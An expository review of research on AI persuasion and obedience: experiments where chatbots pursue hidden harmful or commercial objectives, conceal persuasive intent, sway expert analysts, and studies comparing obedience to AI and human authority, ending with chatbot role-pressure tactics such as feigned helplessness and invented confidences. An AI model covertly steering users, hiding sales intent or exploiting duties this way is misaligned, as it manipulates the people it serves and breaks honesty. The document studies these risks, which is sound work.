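Some tactics may also backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it attacked other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look useless even if it helped a little. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign the tactic used in each conversation.

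Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between tactics and results in a second large study, *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Their project, PUPPET, collected 1,035 conversations about everyday problems. Participants in the United States and the United Kingdom picked a question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 (for loneliness, that AI can provide emotional or mental health support), talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again.

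In some conditions GPT-4o had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the person depend on it, getting them to spend money or weakening their concern for privacy. In others it had a hidden prosocial incentive, which was to support the person's wellbeing, and in others it held ordinary conversations with no hidden incentive. The model had a profile of the participant in three of the six conditions.

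The prosocial conditions matter because a hidden aim can be benign. For example, a chatbot could secretly steer a lonely user towards joining a choir. Shen and colleagues point out that such covert steering may be good for society but still paternalistic towards the user, who might already have thought carefully about how to spend her evenings.

The researchers then ran several existing manipulation and deception detectors on the transcripts. Nearly all of the detectors' scores had correlations close to zero with how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14. Shen and colleagues say the detectors may still be good at identifying manipulative language, which a person can read without being moved by it.

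Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating directly from the transcript and the first rating. Their predicted changes correlated at about 0.4 with the real ones. Some of that correlation may come from the first rating alone, since a person who starts at 95 has almost no room to go up. GPT-4o predicted best on personalised conversations with a harmful incentive. All four models did worst on personalised conversations with a prosocial incentive, perhaps because the steering was less obvious.

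Ratings rose by an average of 3.3 points across all conditions, with a median change near zero and a standard deviation of about 22. This average combines harmful, prosocial and ordinary conversations, so it doesn't measure the effect of a harmful aim alone.

PUPPET includes an ordinary conversation for comparison, which the DeepMind study lacks, and it recorded people's beliefs beforehand. But the AI with hidden incentives was also prompted to use manipulative tactics, so comparing it with ordinary conversation can't separate the effect of the aim from the effect of the tactics. Shen and colleagues also measured only what people said they believed, not what they did.

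### Is a hidden aim enough?

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did separate the two in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people a set of imaginary dilemmas, either financial or emotional, and asked them to rate four options, one best and three harmful, before and after talking to an AI agent. In the financial dilemmas, the harmful options included products that did not exist and products that would make the buyer dependent on them. In the emotional dilemmas, the harmful options were to withdraw from the problem, vent or blame oneself.

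Each person was randomly assigned to one of three agents. The neutral agent's task was to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden objective of steering the user toward a harmful option. The third agent had the same kind of objective, plus a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

| Agent | Moved to a harmful option, financial | Moved to a harmful option, emotional |
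|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and expert strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the results section. For the financial dilemmas, the abstract gives 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent for the manipulative one, which would make the gap about 27 percentage points instead of 33. The gap is large either way, and it is about 30 points in the emotional dilemmas.

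The expert strategies did nothing to raise these numbers. One possible reason is that the agent mostly chose gentle ones.

The chatbot tried to make the user feel good in 29.8 per cent of its replies in the financial dilemmas and 45.8 per cent in the emotional ones, but used guilt trips in no more than about 5 per cent. A chatbot with a hidden objective would probably be pleasant to its user even without a list of strategies.

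The ratings show a slightly different pattern. In the financial dilemmas, people's ratings of the best option fell further with the expert strategies (0.84 standard deviations relative to the neutral agent) than without them (0.59). In the emotional dilemmas, ratings fell further without the strategies. Each agent was tested on only about 39 people in each domain, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the strategies in either direction.

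The expert strategies may have made participants more suspicious. In the financial dilemmas, 28.9 per cent of those who met the agent with these strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked about one, compared with 13.2 per cent for the plain manipulative agent and none for the neutral agent. Most people still called all three agents helpful.

Everyone talked to an agent, so conversation alone can't explain the difference between the neutral and manipulative groups. But the neutral agent also gave good advice, moving 31.7 per cent of people to the best option in the financial dilemmas, compared with only 5.3 per cent for the manipulative agent. The experiment therefore compares good advice with bad advice from an agent that hid its aim, and some of the gap must come from the manipulative group not getting good advice. An agent that openly argued for the harmful option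 would have shown how much the secrecy added.

Participants rated the options first, so we know that many of them moved away from one they had preferred. But they were choosing for fictional people in trouble, and nobody lost any money. Someone who buys a non-existent product because a chatbot recommended it is like the version of Nadia who believed in the consent form.

### Selling books with and without a label

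*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* comes closer to testing openness directly. Its participants were 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. In January and February 2026, each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

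Some shoppers used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of four versions of a chatbot, running on one of five leading models. One version listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another was told to persuade people to take the sponsored books. A third also tried to persuade, but shoppers received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label. The last was told to persuade shoppers while hiding that it was doing so.

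| What shoppers used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a shopper named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Shoppers who noticed no bias scored zero.

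The chatbot format had very little effect. Moving from the search page to a neutral chatbot raised sponsored choices by 4.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance, while instructing the chatbot to persuade raised them by another 34 points. This comparison separates the effect of persuasion from that of conversation more clearly than any other in these studies.

With labels, the share of shoppers who took a sponsored book fell only from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people noticed the label but did not treat what the chatbot said as a sales pitch. Shoppers cannot learn from a label next to one book that the lukewarm description of the other is part of the advertisement.

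Most shoppers who used the persuasive chatbot didn't notice its bias. Without a label, 22.3 per cent reported any bias, and 14.6 per cent did when the chatbot concealed its aim. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it was promoting.

Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive. In the February experiment, the chatbot that hid its intent sold sponsored books to 40.7 per cent of shoppers, and the labelled one to 55.5 per cent. The unlabelled persuasive chatbot was tested in the January experiment, so comparisons with it are a little less reliable. To stay unnoticed, the models had to tone down their pitches, tailoring them to the shopper less often and describing rival books more fairly. An operator would therefore lose some sales by hiding the chatbot's intent, though even the chatbot that hid its intent did much better than neutral descriptions.

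The chatbots rarely made things up. They used superlatives for nearly every sponsored book, and described the others flatly or added warnings and caveats. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbots played down the alternatives in this way. The researchers did not assign these techniques at random, so shoppers who were easily led might have prompted the chatbots to use them more. But if the pattern holds, much of the steering consisted of leaving things out.

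The researchers did not compare shoppers' choices with books they already wanted, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone bought a book against their own judgement. The random sponsorship shows how far the group's choices shifted, but not what any one shopper would otherwise have picked. Unusually, the researchers did ask shoppers to reconsider. Shoppers could keep their book or take $1 instead, and they were given the same choice again after learning which books were sponsored.

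Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book the first time, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the explanation, the share fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop could be chance. Roughly one in seven of the people who had kept a book from a persuasive chatbot gave it up after learning the truth. The rest kept theirs, which the researchers take as a sign of real conviction. That seems fair for those people, but about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and most of them can't have cared much which book they had chosen.

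### Experts and an honest agent with a hidden lean

The book buyers had little at stake and no special knowledge. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (27 October 2026) describes a trial with 50 professional analysts, all specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme for its members.

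The analysts had to make four decisions before giving their recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the example of whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Experts could defend either option in each decision. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent's system prompt was hidden, but it also required the agent to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

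Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. A coin flip decided which option that was, so the analysts would have matched it about half the time if the agent had had no influence. They picked an option 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent of the time when it favoured the alternative, an effect of 72 percentage points.

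Analysts who had already taken a side when the agent gave its view were 53 points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed. This is better evidence of influence over a person's own judgement than a change in a rating, because these analysts had the training to form a view and had formed one. But it doesn't show that they acted *against* their judgement, since a colleague who makes a decent case for the other method can also change an analyst's mind.

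Herdağdelen and colleagues checked whether the agent's lean could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. The lean raised the share who did so by 23 percentage points, but with 50 participants this could be due to chance. If the lean had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in nine (p = 0.11). The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, was also uncertain.

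The earlier decisions may have mattered more. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's preferences about how to analyse the data correctly predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst who chooses the outcome measure and statistical method on the agent's advice may then reach the recommendation by sound reasoning, without feeling pressured.

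Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had given them, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. This could be a sign of hidden influence, but people who accept an argument normally give it as their reason without saying who told them.

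Everyone talked to the same agent and only the direction of its lean varied, so the design separates the agent's influence from the effect of conversation itself very well. But no group knew about the coin flip, and no group's agent used manipulative tactics. The trial therefore shows how much honest argument in a randomly chosen direction can sway people, but not whether secrecy helped. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which makes the plan a somewhat weaker safeguard than usual.

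The analysts had some reason to trust the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Following such an agent on a coding question is sensible, but a coin toss determined the agent's preference on the four decisions in the trial, so its skill at avoiding errors gave the analysts no reason to prefer its side. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along".

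## Do people obey an AI that tells them to do something they object to?

Unlike an argument, an order can succeed even if the person still thinks it wrong, as it did when the worn-down Nadia typed "epilepsy". In the experiments so far, many people did what a machine told them. In most of the short tasks, they obeyed it about as often as they obeyed a human, but they obeyed it less often when that meant a long stretch of dull work or a cut in somebody else's pay. It is much harder to tell whether they objected to what they did, because researchers rarely asked them beforehand.

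### Milgram's experiment

Most of this research builds on experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes one with 40 men who had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each man met an experimenter in a grey coat and a mild-mannered accountant who secretly worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", and the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room.

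The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give him an electric shock one step stronger than the last, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The labels on the switches ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The shocks were fake, but each teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts before he began. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing from him. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

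When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four "prods", and he used each one only if the previous one had failed: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and "You have no other choice, you must go on". This was pressure rather than coercion, since the experimenter threatened nothing and the fourth prod was untrue. A teacher who still refused could leave, and he kept his $4.50 either way.

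In Milgram's obedience experiment, none of the 40 men stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen refused to continue at some point between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26 went to the maximum of 450. Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students to predict the result, and the most pessimistic expected 3 people in 100 to reach the maximum.

Many of the men were visibly distressed. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their skin. Fourteen laughed nervously, three of them uncontrollably, and Milgram had to halt one session because of the laughter. He had not asked the men beforehand whether it was right to shock a stranger who had stopped responding, but their distress is hard to explain if they thought they were doing nothing wrong.

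### What made people stop

Milgram later varied almost every part of the set-up. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of his versions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 per cent went to 450 volts. The rate depended heavily on the version, as this selection shows.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
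| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the strength of the shock | 1 of 40 |
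| Somebody else presses the switches | 37 of 40 |

The closest evidence of what people would have done without orders comes from the version in which teachers chose the shock level themselves. Only one of 40 people went to the highest level. These were different people from the 40 in the first experiment, but the gap is so large that most of the 26 who went to the top in that experiment would very likely have chosen a lower level without orders.

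The versions with an absent experimenter are the most relevant to chatbots, which aren't in the room either. Obedience fell sharply when the authority was only a recording or a voice on the telephone. Unlike a recording, though, a chatbot can answer an objection.

Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment in 2009. He stopped at 150 volts to spare participants the rest of the procedure. He chose that point because, in one of Milgram's versions, 26 of the 33 people who went past it continued to the end. Of Burger's 40 participants, 28 (70 per cent) were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5 per cent) who did so in Milgram's version. Among 30 others who first watched someone refuse, 63 per cent were still ready to continue.

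Historians have strongly criticized Milgram. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that he adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, then reported the results selectively, presenting evidence of how much the situation matters as a conclusion about human nature. This is a reason not to treat the obedience rate of 26 in 40 as a constant. The large differences between versions of his experiment are more informative, and any explanation of his results has to account for them.

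### Why did they go on?

Milgram's explanation was that a person facing an authority can enter an *agentic state*, in which he carries out the authority's wishes and no longer feels fully responsible for what he does. He may know that he is hurting someone and still feel unable to withdraw.

*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports some support for Milgram's idea of an agentic state. When volunteers obeyed orders to send real shocks to another person, they had a weaker sense of agency, felt less responsible and showed less empathy than when they chose freely. Of about 800 volunteers, only 27 disobeyed. But when Milgram asked his participants to divide up responsibility for the learner's suffering, the obedient ones assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), who defend the agentic state in *Becoming a teacher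 can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, reply that people may have felt quite differently while they sat at the switches.

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, think that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the science he stood for, not because they were submitting to him. They call this *engaged followership*. Their best evidence is that people tended to go on when the experimenter's prods appealed to the needs of the experiment, and typically refused when he told them, in the fourth prod, that they had no choice. If people were obeying orders, we would expect the opposite. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from an authority can be an order in effect, and that the fourth prod contradicted an earlier assurance that participants could leave whenever they liked.

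Other evidence for engaged followership is mixed. *Shock Treatment* describes a study in which present-day observers read about the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how much each would make them identify with the experimenter or the learner. Milgram's participants had obeyed more in the versions where the observers expected to identify with the experimenter. But the observers were guessing about other people half a century later. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) ran an online imitation of Milgram's procedure and told some participants that it would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. The neuroscience group went further in the first two studies but not in the third. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they believed they were helping with a marketing test.

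A simpler explanation is embarrassment. To stop, a participant had to defy the experimenter to his face, and Milgram noticed that people dreaded seeming rude. Grzyb and Dolinski report a calculation by Raphaël Künstler that sorts Milgram's versions by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. On average, 55 per cent of people finished in the versions that required a clash, compared with 11 per cent in the others. The versions also differed in other ways, so the clash may not account for the whole gap.

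These explanations differ on whether Milgram's participants acted against their own judgement. If they obeyed out of embarrassment, they did, like the Nadia who gave in at the sixth request. If they obeyed because they believed in the experiment, they did not, like the Nadia who heard about the forklift, except that their reason was a bad one. The agentic state is harder to classify, because a person in it may disapprove of the act without quite regarding it as his own. The participants' distress is evidence against the idea that they all believed in the experiment and were content to continue. But some may have been distressed because they were torn between two things they thought they ought to do.

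The explanations also imply different levels of obedience to an AI. Few people worry about offending a computer, so if embarrassment kept Milgram's participants going, an AI should get less obedience than a human experimenter. If they continued because they believed in the science, an AI could represent that science about as well as a person. If they had handed responsibility to the experimenter, obedience to an AI should depend on whether people think it can take responsibility.

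### Robots in the experimenter's place

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) compared obedience to a humanoid robot with obedience to a professor in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*. Each gave orders to a separate group of 20 participants. The sequence stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts. In each group, 18 people (90 per cent) pressed all ten switches. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two people who refused the professor did so at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot did so at the eighth.

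This shows that people will follow a robot's instructions to hurt someone, but it is weak evidence on whether they obey a robot as readily as a professor. With 20 people in each group, a real difference of 15 or 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The 90 per cent also isn't comparable to Milgram's 65 per cent, because everybody in his first experiment got past 150 volts. The participants presumably knew that scientists had put the robot there, so some may have been obeying the scientists.

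Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, found that people doing tedious work were less likely to obey a humanoid robot supervisor (63 per cent) than a human one (75 per cent). Those supervised by the robot also worked more slowly and less effectively.

Earlier research at the University of Manitoba found a wider gap. Participants changed the endings of computer file names by hand, in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000, and an experimenter prodded them whenever they wanted to stop. Eighty-six per cent obeyed a human experimenter to the end of the session, which could last 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent for a small humanoid robot. In a follow-up, 50 per cent obeyed a machine that looked like a computer server, so a human shape may not matter much. In another experiment, people searched blurry radar images for about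 28 minutes under a human coach and about 10 under a robot.

Researchers found no such gap with embarrassing tasks. They asked people to perform up to 18 increasingly silly acts, such as dancing like a chicken, and about 45 per cent completed all of them, whether the instructions came from an animated character or a human on a video call. The two groups reported similar levels of stress and shame.

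Someone who renames files for an hour is doing something she would rather not do, but she isn't wronging anyone. She may think she ought to continue because she agreed to take part. These experiments therefore test whether people will act against their inclinations. Only Grzyb and colleagues had a machine tell people to do something most of them would consider wrong.

### A rule that costs money

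In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people would follow a pointless rule at their own expense. The 977 participants were Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents apiece, and one coin disappeared every second. Participants could press a stop button at any time and keep the coins that were left.

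The screen also showed a minus sign, and the instructions included a rule to press the button only after it had changed to a plus. It changed after 12 seconds, although participants didn't know that in advance. Someone who pressed at once kept all 20 coins, or $2.00. Someone who obeyed the rule had at most 8 coins left, worth $0.80, so obeying cost at least $1.20. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody. It didn't save time either, because people who pressed early had to wait out the remaining seconds.

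The researchers told 487 people that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and 490 that another Prolific user had. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3 per cent followed the rule, compared with 63.9 per cent in the other group. Unlike the robot experiment, this one had enough participants for the researchers to rule out, with reasonable confidence, a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points.

Obeying cost participants a little less than it appears. Each participant's bonus came from one of four parts of the study, picked at random, and only one part involved the coins. If each part was equally likely to be picked, waiting for the signal cost about 30 cents on average.

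Those who waited lost money, but most probably didn't act against their judgement. When the researchers asked what people should do in situations like this, the median answer was that they should always follow the rule, and those who held this view more strongly were more likely to have waited. The researchers asked this after the coin task, so a few people may have adopted the view to make sense of their loss.

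Other people's opinions mattered too. 44 per cent of participants said they would obey ChatGPT's rule if hardly any of the others disapproved of breaking it, and 74 per cent said they would if nearly all of them did. About a third said they would obey whatever the others thought, and 18 per cent said they would never obey.

Suri and colleagues had expected people to obey a human more than ChatGPT, partly because people would feel closer to a human. Participants moved two circles, one for themselves and one for the rule's author, until the overlap matched how close they felt. On an 11-point scale, closeness averaged 5.7 for a fellow Prolific user and 3.9 for ChatGPT.

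People who felt closer to their rule's author were more willing to obey in the questions about other people's views, by about 2 percentage points for each step on the closeness scale. Closeness made no clear difference in the coins task. Of those who felt relatively close to ChatGPT, 67 per cent followed its rule, compared with 62 per cent of those who felt more distant, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers did not assign closeness at random, so the link may exist only because people who like rules also tend to feel close to others.

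The participants never talked to ChatGPT. They only read one sentence in a university study's instructions stating that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, so it would be a mistake to read their compliance as obedience to a chatbot. In similar tasks where the experimenter set the rule, usually between 51 and 65 per cent of people complied, and Suri and colleagues had earlier found much the same rates for rules from political allies, opponents and strangers. People seem to respond to the existence of a rule and care little about who made it.

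### Advice to lie

People can ignore advice, but they can also take it as permission. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. Each reported point earned £0.50, so a six earned £3, although the researchers paid only a tenth of participants for the task. Nobody could check the reports. If everyone had been honest, the average would have been about 3.5.

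Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people had written some of these pieces, and GPT-J, an early open-source language model, had written the rest after training on the human examples.

| Advice (source not disclosed) | Average report | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 | 21.9% |
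| AI advice to lie | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Human advice to lie | 4.58 | 38.9% |

The AI's advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 points, and human advice to lie did the same. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, though it should have worked too if participants were simply doing as they were told. Higher reports paid more, and people who read no advice were already reporting more than honest rolls would produce. For many participants, then, the advice to lie was probably a welcome excuse for something they were tempted to do anyway.

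Among participants who knew whether a person or an AI had written the advice, those advised to lie later rated inflating a report as more justifiable than those advised to be honest did (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale). When asked to divide responsibility for their reports, participants assigned most of it to themselves, and they gave an AI adviser about the same share as a human one.

Some of the liars may still have acted against their judgement. Even after advice to lie, participants rated inflating a report as rather inappropriate, at 34 out of 100. But they may have been reporting what others think, which Hare called using "ought" in inverted commas. And because the rolls were private, the researchers can't match anyone's moral views to a particular lie.

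Telling people where the advice came from made no difference. Those who knew that an AI had written the advice to lie reported an average of 4.61, compared with 4.59 for those who didn't know. However, participants learned only who or what was advising them, not what the advice was for. The people who wrote the original advice to lie stood to earn £3 if a reader reported a six, and the researchers had forbidden them to mention it.

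In a later experiment, an actual chatbot running on GPT-4o played the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-roll task. This was the last of six studies in *When Humans Obey AI* (2026), which involved 972 people in total. The researchers had developed a ten-item questionnaire, the Obedience to AI Scale, to measure how far a person sees AI as a legitimate authority and defers to it. Participants who scored higher on this scale cheated more.

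This makes it more likely that the questionnaire measures something real, but we can't tell from a correlation how many people cheated because the chatbot told them to. High scorers also tended to be less agreeable and to score higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The researchers describe two routes to obedience, one through submission and the other through dominance and exploitation. Someone who obeys by the second route may welcome the instruction to cheat. Separate experiments test whether language models obey people who tell them to cheat.

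### Orders to cut a single parent's pay

Cheating at dice pays the cheater and harms nobody in particular, but a series of four experiments with 1,701 people used tasks with a specific victim. In the first, 491 participants played a personnel officer at a company that was short of money. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, an assistant who earned $38,500 and was raising a two-year-old alone.

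Participants first proposed a salary. Then their supervisor, who also decided their promotions and pay rises, told them to cut the salary by $4,151 because single parents take more days off. The supervisor was a human personnel specialist for some participants and an AI program for others. Participants then gave a final figure.

People with a human supervisor moved their figure further towards the one they had been given than people with an AI supervisor did. Average adherence, which measures how far people adjusted their first figure after the instruction, was 0.31 under the human and 0.24 under the AI. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the researchers found it again in later experiments, including one with real money at stake.

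The researchers think people obey an AI less because they see less of a mind in it. Participants rated the program as less able to think, plan and feel, and those who saw more of a mind in their supervisor followed the instruction more closely. The researchers also estimated that obedience dropped more under an AI among people who said they generally do what their superiors tell them, so that habit apparently doesn't extend to software.

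This design comes closer than the others to showing people being moved against their own judgement, because each participant recorded a figure before receiving the order. In the first experiment, though, the employee was fictional and no money changed hands. A participant who raised their figure from $1,000 to $2,000 may have given in to a boss, or may have been persuaded that absences are expensive.

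### Why people sometimes obey a machine less

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. The robot experiment by Grzyb and colleagues could have missed a gap as large as the 12 points Maj and colleagues found, so the two results don't really conflict. The studies of the coins task and the dice advice had large enough samples that their results need another explanation.

Participants in the coins task mostly thought that people should follow rules, and many of those who rolled dice wanted the money. Someone who already has a reason to do a thing doesn't need much authority to prompt them, so it makes sense that a human and an AI were equally effective.

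The robot got less obedience than the human experimenter when people had reasons to stop. Renaming thousands of files is boring, but it takes some nerve to say so to a human experimenter every few minutes, and it is easier to walk out on a robot. If people obey because refusing is embarrassing, we would expect this difference, as well as the low obedience in the versions of Milgram's experiment where the experimenter had left the room. The animated character that got people to dance like chickens is a counterexample, unless people can also be embarrassed in front of an animated character.

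Whether people obey orders to harm someone may depend more on who they feel is responsible. A participant who cuts a single parent's pay can tell herself that her boss made the decision, but this is less convincing if the boss is a program that she believes can't understand the order. Participants who rolled dice blamed an AI adviser no less than a human one, but they had profited from the advice and had no victim to think about.

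No experiment has settled this by varying both the task and who gives the order. Researchers could, for example, have both a chatbot and a human tell the same people to do one task that goes against their conscience and another that costs them money.

People can obey an AI less than they obey a human and still obey it often. Nearly half of the Manitoba participants renamed files for a robot until the session ended. Outside the laboratory, a machine usually gives orders on behalf of a person or organization. If the chatbot that arranges Nadia's shifts told her that staff must report a colleague's medical condition, she might not mind being rude to it, but she would know that her employer could read her refusal.

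## How do roles, relationships and appeals to duty put pressure on a user?

The shift chatbot can put pressure on Nadia without giving her an order. It can tell her that good colleagues look out for each other, or that Owen has nobody else to speak up for him, and leave her to infer what she should do. If she accepts that description of herself, refusing means failing as a colleague or a friend. Most theory about this kind of pressure comes from research on humans. Experiments with chatbots support parts of it. People stay longer when a companion chatbot objects to their leaving, and over a month they become sadder about parting from a friendly model. There is much less evidence that a role can get someone to cross a boundary.

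### How altercasting works

A speaker who uses altercasting addresses the listener as the kind of person who would naturally do what he wants. She may accept the role just by answering politely. To refuse after that, she has to say that she isn't that kind of person or that such a person needn't do this, and both are harder to say than a plain no.

The psychologist Anthony Pratkanis divided altercasting into two forms, as AURA Lab explains. In the *manded* form, the speaker tells the listener who she is, as in "You, as a responsible parent". In the *tact* form, he takes a role himself and leaves her to fill the matching one. A salesperson who plays the humble novice turns the customer into the expert, and she may buy confidently to live up to that role. A chatbot can also use the tact form by writing that it gets lonely at night. This form is probably harder to resist, because the speaker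 makes no claim about the listener that she could dispute.

There is little evidence that altercasting works, even between humans. In their 1963 paper, Weinstein and Deutschberger mainly measured how people cast others in roles, using rating scales for six dimensions of altercasting. In their pilot study with college students, the role they assigned a student made little difference. But students who received hostile replies tended to treat the other person as the better judge of the task and to push responsibility onto him.

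In later experiments, psychologists treated surfers, Frisbee players and recreational dancers as experts in their own pastimes. They were more likely than a control group to support absurd proposals, such as requiring yellow paint with purple polka dots on the underside of surfboards. Someone who has just accepted the title of expert may not want to admit that a proposal makes no sense to them.

*The Effects of Altercasting and Counterattitudinal Behavior on Compliance* (Turner, Banas and colleagues, 2010) reports a much larger test outside the laboratory. The researchers left 2,400 apparently lost letters on car windscreens, each with a handwritten note that either simply asked the finder to post the letter or used altercasting. According to AURA Lab, altercasting brought back no more letters than the plain request, and negative altercasting, which implies that only a bad person would refuse,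 brought back significantly fewer. A note can't respond to the finder, though, and nobody will know if she throws the letter away.

Con artists, who can respond to their victims, often use roles. The Sun Journal, an American newspaper, reports that researchers who studied recordings of con artists identified more than 1,100 techniques. Playing a role, or imposing one on the victim, was prominent in virtually every kind of scam. We can't tell from the recordings how many victims would have paid without the role-playing.

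### Four roles a chatbot can offer

Four pairs of roles are especially well suited to a chatbot putting pressure on a user. Each relies on a duty that people do owe one another, and the user can ask a question to find out whether that duty applies.

A health chatbot that writes "I can only help if you're completely open with me" puts itself in the role of expert and the user in the role of patient. Patients have a duty to be frank and to follow the treatment because a clinician needs the facts, has to keep them confidential and must answer for mistakes. Suppose the chatbot then asks how much the user's sister drinks. The user could ask who is responsible for her own treatment and why that person needs to know. If nobody is treating the user, she has no patient's duty to be frank, especially about her sister.

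A workplace chatbot can speak as a manager to an employee, whose duty is to carry out reasonable instructions. Nadia's employer put the chatbot in charge of the rota, so she ought to tell it whether she can work on Friday, but that authority doesn't extend to Owen's diagnosis. If the chatbot asks about the diagnosis, she could ask who at the company wants the information and whether giving it is part of her job.

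Friends owe each other loyalty, and people tend to feel they should answer one confidence with another. JoVE, which publishes educational videos, gives the example of a health aide who calls a client a "friend" to make him more likely to agree to a bath. A companion chatbot can claim to be sharing something it has never told anyone, describe a childhood it didn't have, and ask the user for a secret in return. She doesn't owe it one, because the chatbot risked nothing by telling its story, whereas a human friend who confides in her might end up embarrassed or betrayed.

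A chatbot can also present itself as helpless, which makes the user its rescuer. This appeals to the duty to help someone in serious need when nobody else can, and the user may wonder what will happen to the chatbot if she logs off. An ordinary chatbot runs only when it has a message to answer, so it isn't waiting while she is away, but the plea may still move her. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that the researcher Julian De Freitas traces people's ties to AI companions to the psychological systems through which they give care as well as receive it.

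Users sometimes have good reason to be frank with a chatbot. If a hospital's chatbot passes what it learns to a nurse who needs it, the patient has as much reason to be frank with the chatbot as with the nurse in person.

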